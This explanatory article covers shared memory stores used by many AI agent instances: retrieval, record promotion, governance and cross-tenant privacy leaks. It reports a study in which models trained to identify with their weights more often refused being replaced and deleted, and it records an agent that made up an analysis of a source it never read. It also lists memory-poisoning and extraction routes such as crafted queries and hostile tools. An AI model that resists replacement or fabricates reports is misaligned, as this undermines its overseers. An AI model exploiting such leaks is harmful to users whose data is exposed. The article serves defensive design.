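# Shared memory stores for many AI instances: what is pooled, what leaks, and how the store is corrupted and protected

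## What a shared memory store is and how it differs from a shared identity

A shared memory store is a database outside an AI model that many running copies of the model, or many different AI agents, can read from and write to. Its contents outlast any one session. Developers build such stores because a language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. If one copy works out on Monday how to get a stuck refund through, a copy that meets the same problem on Tuesday has to work it out again. With a shared store, the second copy can look up what the first one found. It can also retrieve errors that the first copy recorded, or information it should not see, such as another customer's details.

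Copies that share a store pool some of their notes, but each still has its own conversation and its own user. A shared identity would go much further, with every copy treating one history as its own past and one set of promises as its own. People can easily confuse the two when they talk about AI systems that "share memories", and several arrangements lie between them.

### Weights, instances, contexts and stores

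A language model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that it learns in training and that determine what text it produces for a given input. An instance is one running copy of the model, using those weights to process one context. The context is the text available to the model at that moment, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents that software has added. A company can run thousands of instances from a single file of weights. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), a philosophical paper on what kind of self a chatbot could have, describes an instance as a transcript combined with a program, and notes that instances serving different users at the same time have no access to each other's memories. Instances can share information only if someone builds a channel between them.

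The store is such a channel. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, gives a formula for how one agent with a store chooses an action *a*. Without its time indices, it reads:

*a* = π(*x*, R(*M*, *x*), *g*)

Here *x* is the latest input, *g* the agent's goals, *M* the store, R the step that reads from it, and π the model with its weights. After each action, an update step revises *M* and may summarise, merge duplicates or delete. When many instances share a store, each has its own *x* and *g*, but *M* is the same for all. Du remarks that one bad write can pollute an agent's store for many steps. When the store is shared, some of those steps happen in other people's conversations.

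The reading step, retrieval, usually works by similarity of meaning. An embedding model turns each record in the store into a long list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. When an instance needs something, the software embeds the query as well and scores each record by the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

similarity(*q*, *r*) = (*q* · *r*) / (|*q*| |*r*|)

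The score is near 1 when the directions almost coincide and near 0 when the texts have little to do with each other. The software picks the few highest-scoring records and pastes their text into the context. The instance then reads them like any other text there, and its weights do not change.

This works well enough that it has become the default, but similarity is a crude guide. Du gives the example of a user who asks "Why did that crash?" and needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may not resemble the question much. The score also doesn't measure whether a record is true, current, or meant for this reader. For example, two companies' refund rules have similar embeddings because both are about refunds.

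### One record, from writing to deletion

Suppose a firm runs 500 instances of a customer-support agent for 40 client companies, and all the instances share one memory store. Each client is a tenant, meaning a customer organisation whose data the service must keep separate from everyone else's. Instance 212 is working for a luggage shop when a customer's refund fails with the error code R-31. By trial and error, it learns that the code means the card has expired and that the refund goes through once the customer supplies a new one. The other 39 clients use the same payment software, so this lesson would help them too. The shop's 30-day limit on refunds is useful only for work on the shop's behalf, and the customer's card number is not useful in any other conversation.

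*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the lifecycle of such a record into six phases: write, store, retrieve, execute, share and propagate, and forget and rollback.

For the write, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, supply a compact notation:

*w* = (*a*, *c*, *s*, *t*, *p*)

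The five items are the writing agent, the content, the scope, the time and the provenance. In the example, *a* is instance 212 and *c* is the sentence "R-31 means the card has expired; ask for a new card and reissue the refund". The scope *s* is the set of instances and principals entitled to see the record, here those of all 40 tenants. A principal is a person, organisation or agent on whose authority something reads or writes. The provenance *p* records who wrote the record and from which sources, here as a pointer to the transcript of the luggage shop's case. If instance 212 had first kept the lesson in private notes, moving it to the common store would be a promotion, and someone or something has to decide which notes to promote.

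Next the software embeds and indexes the record. Later it may merge the record with others. Du describes a support agent that handles hundreds of returns and condenses them into a rule about which customers qualify for an express replacement. Such a rule is a derived record. At the invented firm, the software might condense R-31 and thirty similar cases into "failed refunds are usually expired cards". This summary is shorter and vaguer than the original records, and it may be wrong.

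A week later instance 35, which serves a hotel chain, retrieves R-31. Margalit and colleagues write retrieval as *r* = f(*q*, *a*, *g*, *t*), where *a* is now the agent that asks, *g* is the set of access rules and *t* is the set of time conditions. In their design, the software uses similarity only to find candidates. It then discards those the reader isn't allowed to see, works out which version is current, attaches the origin and returns a ranked list. (Deployed services may not apply the access rules on every route to a record.) Instance 35 gets the sentence and asks the hotel guest for a new card. The record has now had an effect outside the database that no later edit to the store can undo.

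Instance 35 may then write its own record reporting the success, or put the tip into a handover note for the hotel chain. The lesson now exists in several places. Suppose the payment company changes the meaning of R-31 in June. The operator can mark the old record as superseded, delete it, or roll back, which returns all or part of the store to an earlier state and loses the good records written since. None of these is enough alone if copies remain. *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), points out that removing an original conversation does not fully remove the information if its contents survive in a summary, a profile or a cache.

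Whether to supersede or delete a record depends on what was wrong with it. Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue for keeping a false record visible with its correction attached, because silently overwriting it also loses the lesson that the earlier record failed. That seems right for R-31, but a card number that slipped into the text should be deleted.

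### Blackboards and a database for robots

Shared memory stores are older than language models. *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (Nii, 1986) names Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program that evolved between 1971 and 1976, as the first blackboard system. In a blackboard system, several specialist programs monitor one common data structure. When a program can add a partial solution, such as a guess at a word, it posts it there for the others to build on. Because all the programs work on the same problem, there is little need to restrict which of them can read the blackboard.

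RoboEarth brought the idea to machines with separate tasks in separate places. *A World Wide Web for Robots* (Waibel, Beetz and colleagues, 2011) presented it as an open database to which any networked robot could upload maps, object models and "action recipes". In the paper's hypothetical example, robot A learns to serve a drink to a hospital patient and uploads what it learned, so that robot B, new to the task, can download it as a starting point. The team built part of this and tested it in a mock hospital room, where a robot with no prior knowledge of the room or the task downloaded a recipe, a map and models of the bottle and the bed, then served the drink. In another test, a precise robot arm learned how a cupboard door swings and uploaded a description, which a less accurate robot used to open the door.

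In their maze experiment, the robots instead shared a table of numbers that scored every possible move from every square. Two types of robot with different hardware took turns in a maze of 48 squares. Each robot downloaded the table, improved it during its run and uploaded it again, until the table led every robot along the shortest path. The table merges the results of all the runs, so no entry belongs to one robot's experience. In that respect, it is more like shared learning in a neural network than a set of notes.

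Waibel and colleagues expected privacy, legal and safety problems, but thought the technical difficulties were much larger, chiefly that robots with different hardware could not use each other's data. Language models have much less of that difficulty because any of them can read a note that another one wrote, so the privacy, legal and safety risks now matter more by comparison. According to the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), early teams of language-model agents kept separate memories and passed messages, which led to duplicated work and heavy communication. Later designs gave all agents a central store, and their developers ran into clutter, agents competing to write, and a lack of permission-aware access control.

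### Degrees of sharing

Operators can let instances share much less than a common store, or much more. The table runs from the least to the most.

| What the instances share | What one instance passes to the others | What the operator can undo |
|---|---|---|
| The same weights only | Nothing from its own work | Ending a session ends its context; there is nothing to recall elsewhere |
| Selected records | Chosen facts, cases and procedures, as text | Single records, provided the operator also finds the copies and derived records |
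| Whole transcripts or live context | Everything in the session, including private details and false starts | The transcript, but not what other instances have already taken from it |
| Weight updates learned from all instances | Changed behaviour, with no separate text to inspect | In practice the whole update, by going back to older weights |
| Full shared identity | One history and one set of commitments, which each instance acts on as its own | Little, short of retraining or replacing the model |

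One system can hold both selected records and whole transcripts. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a hybrid in which each agent keeps its task histories private, while the team shares the procedures distilled from them and statistics on which agents do which tasks well. Their fully shared alternative pools the histories too. They expect this to promote reuse but make retrieval noisier as more agents write to the pool.

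Agents can share live context as cached computation as well as text. While a model reads, it computes intermediate numbers, and software can cache these to avoid processing the same text twice. The position paper *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (Yu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of a protocol for sharing such caches between agents as one of two important gaps. Lin and colleagues cite a study of a system that reused cached state, in which a model sometimes reached a different decision from the cache than from a fresh reading of the same visible text, because the cache carried information from the context in which the system had built it. An auditor who reads only the text would miss that information.

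With weight updates the separate record disappears. Suppose *N* copies start from the same weights *W*, and copy *i*, after learning from its own data, arrives at a change Δᵢ. Averaging gives every copy the new weights

*W*′ = *W* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / *N*

If instance 212 had passed on its discovery in this way, the operator would have no entry for R-31 to delete. An operator who had saved Δ₂₁₂ could subtract its share from the weights, but that would also remove everything else instance 212 had learned in that round. By then, the other copies would also have computed further changes from weights that included that share. The usual remedy is to return to an earlier saved version and lose all later learning.

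### What a shared identity would add

An experiment by Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, suggests that an instance can have access to everything another instance knows without regarding that instance as itself. They told five open-weight models about a second deployment with the same weights, context, objective and preferences, running in an independent environment, and asked whether that deployment was the model itself. Fewer than 1% of the answers were yes.

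Training did change whether a model treated another instance as the same self. Hao and Ho fine-tuned each model on 1,200 short question-and-answer pairs that stated what "I" refers to, with no preferences, intentions or value judgements in them. When the pairs identified "I" with the weights, 70% of answers accepted the identical deployment as the same self. The figure was 80% when "I" meant the goal, 83% when it meant the preferences, and zero when it meant the single running process. Instances can therefore have all the same information without treating each other as one self, or treat each other as one self with no channel between them.

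The difference matters when an instance makes a commitment. Suppose instance 212 promises a customer of the luggage shop a refund by Friday. A shared store records that instance 212 made this promise for the luggage shop on a certain date. Another instance that takes over the case can honour the promise, but one that works for the hotel chain should never retrieve the record. If the instances fully shared an identity, all 500 would have made the promise, and it would no longer be obvious on whose behalf.

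A shared identity also changes how a model responds to its operator. Models trained to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to refuse a proposal to replace those weights and delete every copy. But they approved shutting down the current deployment and handing its work to an identical one in 74% of cases, compared with 47% for models without this training. The models were choosing among labelled options in written scenarios, so it is unclear how far these results would carry over to a deployed agent with real control over its own copies.

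### How much to share

The best-known argument for sharing more than records comes from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he argues that a brain, or an analogue computer whose learning depends on the quirks of its own hardware, can teach another only by having it imitate its outputs, which is slow. Digital copies of one model can each study different data and then average their weight changes, so that every copy gains what the others learned. He says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. In the abstract of his 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol, he puts their advantage over humans in sharing information at "millions of times", but gives no calculation.

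The mechanism is sound and gives reason to expect a lot from pooled learning, but it applies only to copies that are still learning by changing their weights. A support agent whose weights stay fixed while it works learns nothing from its daily cases this way, so its operator has to use records of those cases or retrain the agent.

There are also more modest reasons to share a good deal. Selecting what to store loses information. Du describes how repeated summarising tends to drop rare but important details, such as an instruction never to call the production database directly, which survives one round of compression but is gone by the third. A store of full transcripts would still have it. Memory also helps agents continue work across sessions. In one benchmark that Du reports, replacing an agent's active memory with only a long context cut task completion from over 80% to about 45% on jobs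 that ran across several sessions, though this result is more about having memory at all than about pooling it. On pooling itself, *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agents which freely exchanged experiences built up a more diverse collective memory and did better on open-ended tasks. Sharing also helps agents coordinate, since agents that read the same plan need fewer messages to divide the work.

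Cuadros and colleagues, however, describe a trade-off. Agents that share too little repeat each other's errors, while agents that share too much grow alike, make the same mistakes together and pass false memories around. Their viewpoint article draws on one running system, so it shows that the worry is plausible but doesn't measure the size of the problem. If three instances each get a question wrong 10% of the time, independently, a majority vote among them is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three rely on the same record and that record is wrong 10% of the time, the vote is also wrong 10% of the time, which is no better than asking one instance. Instances with the same weights are already not fully independent, which makes the remaining independence more valuable.

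Privacy and accountability are more direct reasons against fuller sharing. A transcript from the luggage shop contains the customer's card number even if no one needs it, while a well-chosen record leaves it out. A record can also include its writer's name and its source, but averaged weights don't preserve that information for a single lesson.

A firm with 40 tenants is probably better off keeping separate records and choosing what to share between them, because mistakes are then easier to reverse. Any rule for choosing will sometimes let through something that shouldn't be shared, and with separate records the operator has a fair chance of finding and removing it. That chance shrinks with each further degree of sharing. A research group whose agents all work on one project, with no outside users, has less reason to limit sharing this way. It has few secrets to keep between its agents, and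 it needs their errors to be independent mainly where one agent checks another's work.

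## Deciding what goes into the common store

When instance 212 closes the luggage shop's refund case, it has six kinds of thing it could pass on. It has a fact, that R-31 means an expired card. It has a past case, the transcript in which the refund failed and then went through. From that case it could draw a lesson, such as "read the error code before escalating a failed refund", or write an executable procedure, a script that detects R-31, asks for a new card and reissues the refund. It also has a customer preference, for email over phone calls, and the credential it used to do the work, the key to the shop's payment account.

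The operator has to decide which of these belong in a store that serves all 40 tenants. The choice depends on how useful a record is to other instances, how sensitive it is, how easily someone can check it, and how much damage it could do if wrong. The table gives rough judgements for a firm like this one.

| Kind of record | Use to other instances | Sensitivity | Ease of checking | Damage if wrong |
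|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact about the world | High where others use the same systems | Usually low | Good: compare it with documentation, or try it | The same wrong answer, repeated until someone notices |
| Past case | Moderate: the reader must find the part that matters | High: names, accounts, business details | Mixed: logs show what happened, but not why it worked | An instance copies steps that do not fit its own case |
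| Distilled lesson | High, across many tasks | Low after careful cleaning | Poor: it may hold for one tenant and fail for another | Many slightly worse decisions that are hard to trace |
| Executable procedure | High for repeated tasks | Low to moderate: code can contain account names or keys | Good for the situations a tester thinks of | High: software acts on it at once |
| User preference | High for the same user's other agents, near zero for anyone else's | High | Good: ask the user | Small for the right user, larger if applied to the wrong one |
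| Credential | None beyond the people entitled to it | Highest | Good: it works or it does not | A failed login if wrong, a compromised account if it leaks |

More useful entries are often harder to check. An operator can look up the error code R-31 in the payment company's documentation. The lesson that customers accept a replacement more readily than a refund would help far more instances, but it can't be looked up, so testing it would take outcomes from many cases. Procedures are easier to test but do more harm when the tests miss something. A script that reissues refunds without checking whether the first one went through late will sometimes pay twice.

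A user's preferences also belong in a shared store, but one shared among the agents that work for that user. Lum and Zhang (2026), in *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization*, built such a store for three agents. One recorded the user's lasting preferences, another recorded the current task, and the third answered questions using what the other two had written. In tests on invented users with deliberately vague questions ("What should I focus on next?"), a judge model scored from 1 to 5 how well the answers used the preferences. With GPT-4o, the shared store averaged 4.69, against 1.05 for a standard memory service. But they had set that service to keep each agent's memory private, so the gap mostly shows that an assistant cannot use preferences it isn't given. Pasting the whole profile into the prompt scored 4.61.

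Credentials should stay out of the common store. An instance can record that a task needs the payment account without storing the key. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (Pedada, Dhavala and Patil, 2026) describes a platform at Apple that works roughly this way. Its agents write programs that display company data, and those programs hold no credentials. A central service makes each data connection for them, but only if the user's current project includes that connection.

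### From private note to shared record

Suppose the firm decides to share facts and lessons. Moving R-31 from instance 212's private notes to the common store then takes five steps.

The process begins after a support case closes, when a model reads the transcript and proposes anything worth keeping. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a working version of this step. A judge model labels each finished attempt a success or a failure without an answer key. Another model call then extracts several items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a body, taking strategies from the successes and warnings from the failures. On a set of online-shopping tasks, the judge's labels were right 72.7% of the time. A support firm can do better by waiting for the payment system to confirm a refund before it proposes anything.

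Next the software removes identifying details: the customer's name, card number and order number, and the name of the shop. Simple pattern-matching finds most card numbers, but a model or a person has to catch descriptions that identify someone without naming them, such as "the bride whose suitcases arrived after the wedding". The provenance can also reveal private information. If R-31's source field points to the luggage shop's transcript, anyone who sees that field learns that the shop had trouble with a refund. The operator should keep the pointer where its auditors can follow it but other tenants can't.

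Then a model generalises the case into a rule. Instance 212 saw one refund fail and one new card fix it. "R-31 means the card has expired" already goes a little beyond that evidence, since the new card may have worked for some other reason, and "failed refunds are usually expired cards" goes far beyond it. A wider rule helps more readers but is more likely to be wrong for some of them. It helps to store the evidence with the rule. *G-Memory* (2025), a memory design for teams of agents, has separate graphs for the agents' exchanges, past queries with their status (failed or resolved), and general insights. It links each query to its own record of the agents' exchanges, and labels the links between insights with the query that connects them. A reviewer who doubts an insight can therefore trace it to the work behind it.

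The fourth step assigns each item a scope. R-31 is shared with all 40 tenants, the luggage shop's refund limit only with that shop, and the customer's preference for email only with the shop's instances that handle that customer. Choosing the right scope and enforcing it in software are separate problems.

In the last step, admission, the software compares the candidate with what the store already has. *AIM* (Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to decide whether to create a new record, update an old one, or do nothing because the store already covers it. The model compares a candidate for sharing only with shared records, and a private one only with the same user's private records, so that the comparison does not leak somebody else's note. A candidate that passes this and any security checks enters the store. Otherwise it stays private, as it also should when nobody has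 decided whether to share it. Lum and Zhang's software treats a record as private if its sharing label is missing or malformed.

A record kept private can still be added to the common store later. R-31 could stay in instance 212's notes until an instance working for another tenant encounters the same code and the same remedy works. Two independent cases are much better evidence than one, and a record that either tenant could have written reveals less about each of them.

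### Who makes the decision

The designs in use differ mainly in who or what decides whether a record moves from private to shared memory. A developer can set the rule in advance, a model can judge each record, a person can approve it, or each receiving agent can decide for itself.

Pedada and colleagues fixed the rule in advance. Their unit of sharing is a workspace, a saved project that one user can hand to another. It keeps four categories of information:

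- task specifications, such as the rule that a dashboard should show targets in green once a team reaches 95% of them;
- data schemas, which give the names, types and summary statistics of the columns in a table;
- tool configurations, which list the available tools and data sources and how to call them;
- output constraints, chiefly that a generated program must load its data when it runs and never contain the data itself.

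The workspace also keeps the finished artifact, such as the dashboard, and its earlier versions. It drops conversation transcripts, the model's reasoning, tool call logs, temporary files and unsaved changes. A colleague in another region can load the workspace, connect their own sales data and get the same dashboard without seeing the first user's conversation with the model. Owners and stewards can edit a workspace. Viewers can load it and extend it with their own data, but cannot change the original.

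This rule is predictable and takes little work to apply, since nobody has to judge individual records. But it also discards a lot of useful information, including failed tool calls and the workarounds for them. Instance 212 learned about R-31 from just such a failed call and workaround, and in this design the lesson would survive only if a person typed it into the task specification. Pedada and colleagues accept that an agent's own error-recovery tricks could be worth keeping, but leave them to future work because a trick that works on one kind of data may fail on another.

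AIM has a model decide record by record. After extracting a memory from a user's message, the model labels it private or public, following written guidance. Team deadlines, announcements and shared resources count as signs of public information, while personal preferences, individual schedules, direct messages and health or financial details count as private. The rule for reading is then short:

*V*(*u*, *m*) is true if *m* is public, or if *m* is private and *u* owns it

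Here *V*(*u*, *m*) means that user *u* may see memory *m*. Johnson and colleagues tested the labels on a benchmark of 672 invented messages from 93 users. A language model generated the messages, which covered coding help, customer support, education and travel, and researchers checked them by hand. The best of five models, GPT-5.4, agreed with the reference label 96.0% of the time on average, and the weakest, Llama-3.3-70B, agreed 89.5% of the time.

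Those figures overstate performance because private memories outnumber public ones in the benchmark by 150 to 56. Labelling everything private would be right about 73% of the time and would never expose anyone. Accuracy also counts both kinds of mistake equally. If a model wrongly keeps the weather report private, a few users miss a useful tip, but if it makes a medical detail public, every user can retrieve it. If instances proposed 1,000 memories a week in the benchmark's proportions and the model mislabelled 4% of the private ones, it would publish about 29 private memories every week. An operator would want to know the error rate on private memories alone and to set the threshold so that doubtful cases stay private.

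People are also unsure how to classify some cases. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a customer who writes that a package seems delayed and asks whether the weather is to blame. The message combines a private matter, the customer's own package, with a public one, a storm that holds up deliveries across a region. Splitting the message in two would be better than trying to find one label for all of it.

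Two labels, private and public, are also too few for a firm with tenants. Everyone who works for the luggage shop needs to know its 30-day limit, so the limit can't be private to one user. It can't be public either, because an instance working for the hotel chain might apply it to hotel guests. Johnson and colleagues suggest narrower audiences as a later improvement. They also acknowledge that any user can put a false statement into public memory, since the classifier checks only whether a memory is private.

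Cuadros and colleagues focus more on which memories should influence other agents at all. They divide memory into four layers according to how much scrutiny each needs. Agent-local memory holds what makes one agent different from another, such as a fraud reviewer's habit of distrusting new accounts, and stays private by default. Institutional memory holds the events, decisions and lessons that should change how several agents behave, so it needs evidence and explicit approval. Archive memory holds old documents and research that agents may look up without treating them as current guidance. Project memory holds handover notes and the state of unfinished work, and mostly needs to be practical. At the support firm, R-31 would be a candidate for institutional memory, last year's transcripts would go to the archive, and a note that the hotel guest will call back at four would be project memory.

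Cuadros and colleagues compare admission to the institutional layer to selection in breeding: agents keep producing variants, and some procedure determines which ones last. Even a store that keeps whatever agents write is selecting, though only for having been written down. Automatic tests select for what they measure. Principles written by people and enforced by software can cover many more decisions, but miss whatever the principles leave out. Human approval can take account of judgement and honesty, which are hard to measure, but it adds delay and the approver's biases. Cuadros and colleagues recommend automatic selection where good measurements exist and human approval elsewhere, without ranking the options.

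The system is small and has a single operator. Before the operator introduced approval, a file of automatic notes had picked up three plausible but false entries, which stayed there until an audit. By late April 2026 the shared layer had 12 event records, 10 of them approved, and 8 approved principles. Approval did not stop an agent from later making up an analysis of a source it had not read. The operator recorded the incident and used it to approve a new principle that agents should abstain when they do not know. One person can review a few dozen records with care, but at the support firm, if each of the 500 instances proposed two records a day and a reviewer spent one minute on each, the reviews would take almost 17 hours a day.

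The remaining option is to let every receiver decide. *Mesh Memory Protocol* (Xu, 2026), a paper from the company that developed this openly published protocol, describes agents that send each other notes with seven fixed fields, including the issue, the intent and the sender's perspective. Each receiver judges each field against its own role and stores only its own restatement of what it accepts. A fraud reviewer could accept that R-31 means an expired card but reject the advice to reissue the refund immediately. This keeps agents different from one another, which Cuadros and colleagues also want. But it leaves no common record to correct, so if the meaning of R-31 changes in June, the operator may have to find and fix hundreds of paraphrases.

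The support firm can combine these approaches. A fixed rule should exclude credentials and customer records, regardless of how a model classifies them. A model can sort most of what remains and keep doubtful cases private. Human reviewers then have a manageable number of items to check, namely the procedures and the records that would reach every tenant.

### How much pooling helps

Before the current designs, researchers were already testing whether agents do better with a common pool of memories. Johnson and colleagues credit Gao and Zhang's *INMS* (2024) with showing that shared pools improve how agents answer questions. Later results better indicate how large the gains are and where they come from.

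Tang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Agent KB*, come closest to testing a store that different agents can use. They collected logs from about 7,500 tasks in four datasets, had a model turn the logs into structured entries, and gave the entries to an agent working on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 questions that require web research, reasoning and tool use. The agent first tried each question alone. Two helper agents, which didn't know whether its answer was right, then looked up relevant entries and gave it advice, and it tried again. With GPT-4.1, the success rate rose from 55.15% (91 questions) to 61.21% (101 questions).

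Part of that gain comes from trying twice. When Tang and colleagues removed the retrieval step and kept the rest, the agent still reached 57.58%, or 95 questions, so the stored experience accounts for about six of the ten extra answers. When raw logs replaced the structured entries, the agent scored 58.18%, one question better than with no retrieval. The full system's net gain of ten came from correcting 25 answers and spoiling 15 that had been right. If the store made no difference and each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time. The GPT-4.1 result is weak evidence by itself, but other results agree with it. Claude 3.7 gained 6.66 points on the same questions, and five models gained between 2.3 and 8.7 points on a benchmark of software repairs, using a separate store built from about 3,000 coding problems.

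Ouyang and colleagues tested a single agent that started with an empty store and added to it while working through a series of tasks. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic copies of websites, their method raised the success rate of all three models they tried and reduced the average number of steps.

| Model | No memory | Raw records of past attempts | Workflows from successes | Distilled lessons |
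|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

On a benchmark of real software bugs, the lessons added 4.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the shopping tasks, adding lessons from failures to those from successes raised the score from 46.5% to 49.7%. The workflow method's score fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when it was also given failures, presumably because it had no way to mark a failed attempt as something to avoid.

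Both experiments therefore favour distilled records over raw ones, which are also more sensitive. Neither experiment involved different users or tenants. Agent KB drew on public datasets, and ReasoningBank's agent learned only from its own work, so there were no secrets to protect and no conflicts between customers' rules. The models date from 2025 and failed about half of these tasks, so a store had plenty of room to help. A stronger model would probably gain less from general advice about using websites, but it would still need R-31, because the meaning of one payment company's error code may not be in its training data.

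Pedada and colleagues tested tasks closer to everyday office work. In one experiment, an agent built a dashboard to a written specification and later received new data and an instruction to regenerate the dashboard. It succeeded in 12 of 12 trials with the selected memory, in 8 of 12 with the full transcript, and in none with neither. The experiment was designed so that an agent without memory would fail, because the specification included a background colour it had no way to know. The difference between the selected memory and the transcript is too small to rule out chance. The transcript used about twice as many input tokens (the units of text a model reads) as the selected memory, and in all four failures with the transcript the agent produced no dashboard at all.

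Memory mattered less when users could repeat their instructions. The agent completed 23 of 24 recurring tasks with selected memory, 19 with no memory and 17 with full transcripts, but none of these differences was statistically significant. On the eight tasks that involved adapting one team's workspace for another, it completed 8, 7 and 6 respectively. The time saving was clearer, with the average task taking 68 seconds with selected memory and 285 without, although in 18 of the 24 tasks the software only loaded new data into an old dashboard and never called the model.

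### When sharing is worth the risk

A store can raise the average success rate and still do more harm than good, because a false record may cost more than a true one saves. Take some invented numbers. A true record saves its reader 5 minutes per use. A false one costs 60, because the instance tries the wrong remedy, the refund fails again, and a person has to sort it out. If a fraction *f* of such records is false, the average gain per use is

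(1 − *f*) × 5 − *f* × 60 = 5 − 65*f* minutes

This is zero when *f* = 5/65, or about 7.7%. Sharing saves time on average if fewer than 7.7% of the records are false, and wastes time if more are.

With *N* uses, the total gain is *N* × (5 − 65*f*). A larger *N* increases the size of the gain or loss but doesn't turn one into the other, so opening the store to 40 tenants instead of one doesn't change the 7.7% threshold. It does increase the damage that any one false record can do. A false record wastes 10 hours if instances use it ten times, and 2,000 hours if they use it 2,000 times before anyone notices. A record with that reach is also worth much more effort to an attacker.

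The threshold depends heavily on the kind of record. It is *s* / (*s* + *c*), where *s* is the saving from a true record and *c* is the loss from a false one. A refund script that saves 20 minutes when it is right, and does harm equivalent to losing 2,000 minutes when it pays people twice, breaks even at a 1% chance of being wrong. A note on how one customer likes their emails laid out, which saves a minute or wastes two, breaks even at 33%. It makes sense to test scripts thoroughly and to let notes about layout through with hardly any checking.

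Benchmarks give a corrected answer and a spoiled one equal weight, even when the new error does more harm than the correction prevents. With GPT-4.1, Agent KB corrected 25 answers and spoiled 15, a net gain of 10 questions. If each correction saved 5 minutes and each new error wasted 60, the same result would save 125 minutes and lose 900, for a net loss of 775. Some of the 15 errors may not come from bad records, since a second attempt alone can spoil a right answer. Still, a firm that reads about a six-point improvement should consider how much harm errors do in its own work.

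ReasoningBank gives some reason to be less strict. Its judge mislabelled 27% of attempts, far above 7.7%, and the store still helped. In simulations, success rates hardly changed as the judge's accuracy varied between 70% and 90%, although perfect labels gave the best result. A wrong label doesn't always produce a false lesson, and a poor tip about a shopping website may add only a few clicks. The formula depends on the fraction of records that mislead a reader, which an operator can estimate only by checking what happens when records are used.

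Privacy adds a cost that does depend on the number of readers. Suppose a record still contains a detail that could identify somebody's customer. Each principal who can read it has a probability *q* of noticing and misusing the detail, independently of the others, and misuse does harm worth *L* minutes, however many principals are involved. With *n* such principals, the expected privacy cost is

*L* × [1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ]

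When the chance of misuse is small, this is close to *n* × *q* × *L*, so each added reader increases it by about the same amount. Any principal that can read the record counts towards *n*, even if none of its instances ever needs it.

Suppose the record explains a customs form for goods returned from abroad. Only 12 of the 40 tenants ship abroad, and each one's instances use the record 10 times a year. If 2% of such records are false, each use saves 3.7 minutes on average, or 444 minutes a year across the 12 tenants. Let *q* be 1%.

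| Who can read the record | Time saved | Net gain if misuse costs 500 minutes | Net gain if misuse costs 2,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 tenants that ship abroad | 444 | 387 | 217 |
| All 40 tenants | 444 | 278 | −218 |

Sharing the record with the other 28 tenants saves no time, and if the detail is sensitive enough, including them makes sharing do more harm than good. Removing the detail before promotion would help most, since it reduces the risk from every reader. When the operator can't be sure that the cleaning caught everything, it should start with the tenants that clearly need the record and add others as their instances run into the same form, because it can't undo a disclosure.

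## How private information leaks between users through the store

A private record leaks when its contents reach someone outside its scope. That person may be a customer who asked an ordinary question or someone trying to extract other people's records. Information can also leak without the record being reproduced, when an outsider learns that it exists or infers its contents.

| Route | What the reader must be able to do | What comes out |
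|---|---|---|
| Pooled retrieval | Ask an ordinary question | Another user's record, often word for word |
| Crafted questions | Send many questions and read the answers | Stored records, a few at a time |
| A hostile tool | Supply a tool that the victim's agent calls | The victim's own records |
| Membership inference | Guess a record's contents and test the guess | Whether the record exists |
| Derived records | Ask about a summary, and know some background | A conclusion about a person or project |
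| Unplanned shared state | Depends on the flaw: measure response times, or simply log in | Anything from one confirmed guess to whole conversations |

### Pooled retrieval returns another customer's record

Suppose a hotel guest asks instance 35 why a refund hasn't arrived. If the support firm keeps all 40 tenants' case notes in one index and retrieves the five best matches, one of them may be a note from the luggage shop that contains a stranger's name and the amount owed. The instance may then present the stranger's refund as the guest's own, although the guest has done nothing unusual.

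*Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) attributes these leaks to retrieval systems ranking documents by relevance rather than authorisation. If 40 tenants each had the same number of notes about refunds, and similarity had nothing to do with ownership, on average 39 of every 40 results would belong to another tenant. A hotel's own notes will usually match its guests' questions better than other tenants' notes do, which lowers that share, but ranking by similarity doesn't guarantee that it falls to zero.

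Searches also tend to return far more than the reader needs. In an example from *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026), two stored records were relevant to a question about a login service. Mem0, a memory product for agents, returned 18 records, only one of which was relevant. With a single user, the other 17 only take up space in the context, but in a pooled store any of them could belong to another user.

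Mudgal, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of leak in *MemLeak*, using synthetic users. As Lin and colleagues report, they traced it to pooled retrieval and found that any of three changes can block it:

- partitioning the store, so that a search covers only the user's own part;
- filtering by ownership metadata, so that the search skips records with a different owner;
- checking ownership on the returned context, after the search but before the model reads the results.

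If the software filters before ranking, instance 35 gets the hotel chain's five best notes. If it ranks first and checks afterwards, four of the top five may belong to other tenants, leaving the instance with one note even though the hotel chain has plenty more. The operator can compensate by fetching more candidates. But a late check also catches records that arrived by a route where a programmer forgot the filter. For example, AgentMemory, another memory system, failed the cross-user isolation test in the *Structured Belief State* benchmark, and a later issue report found that its shared search left out the filter for agent scope.

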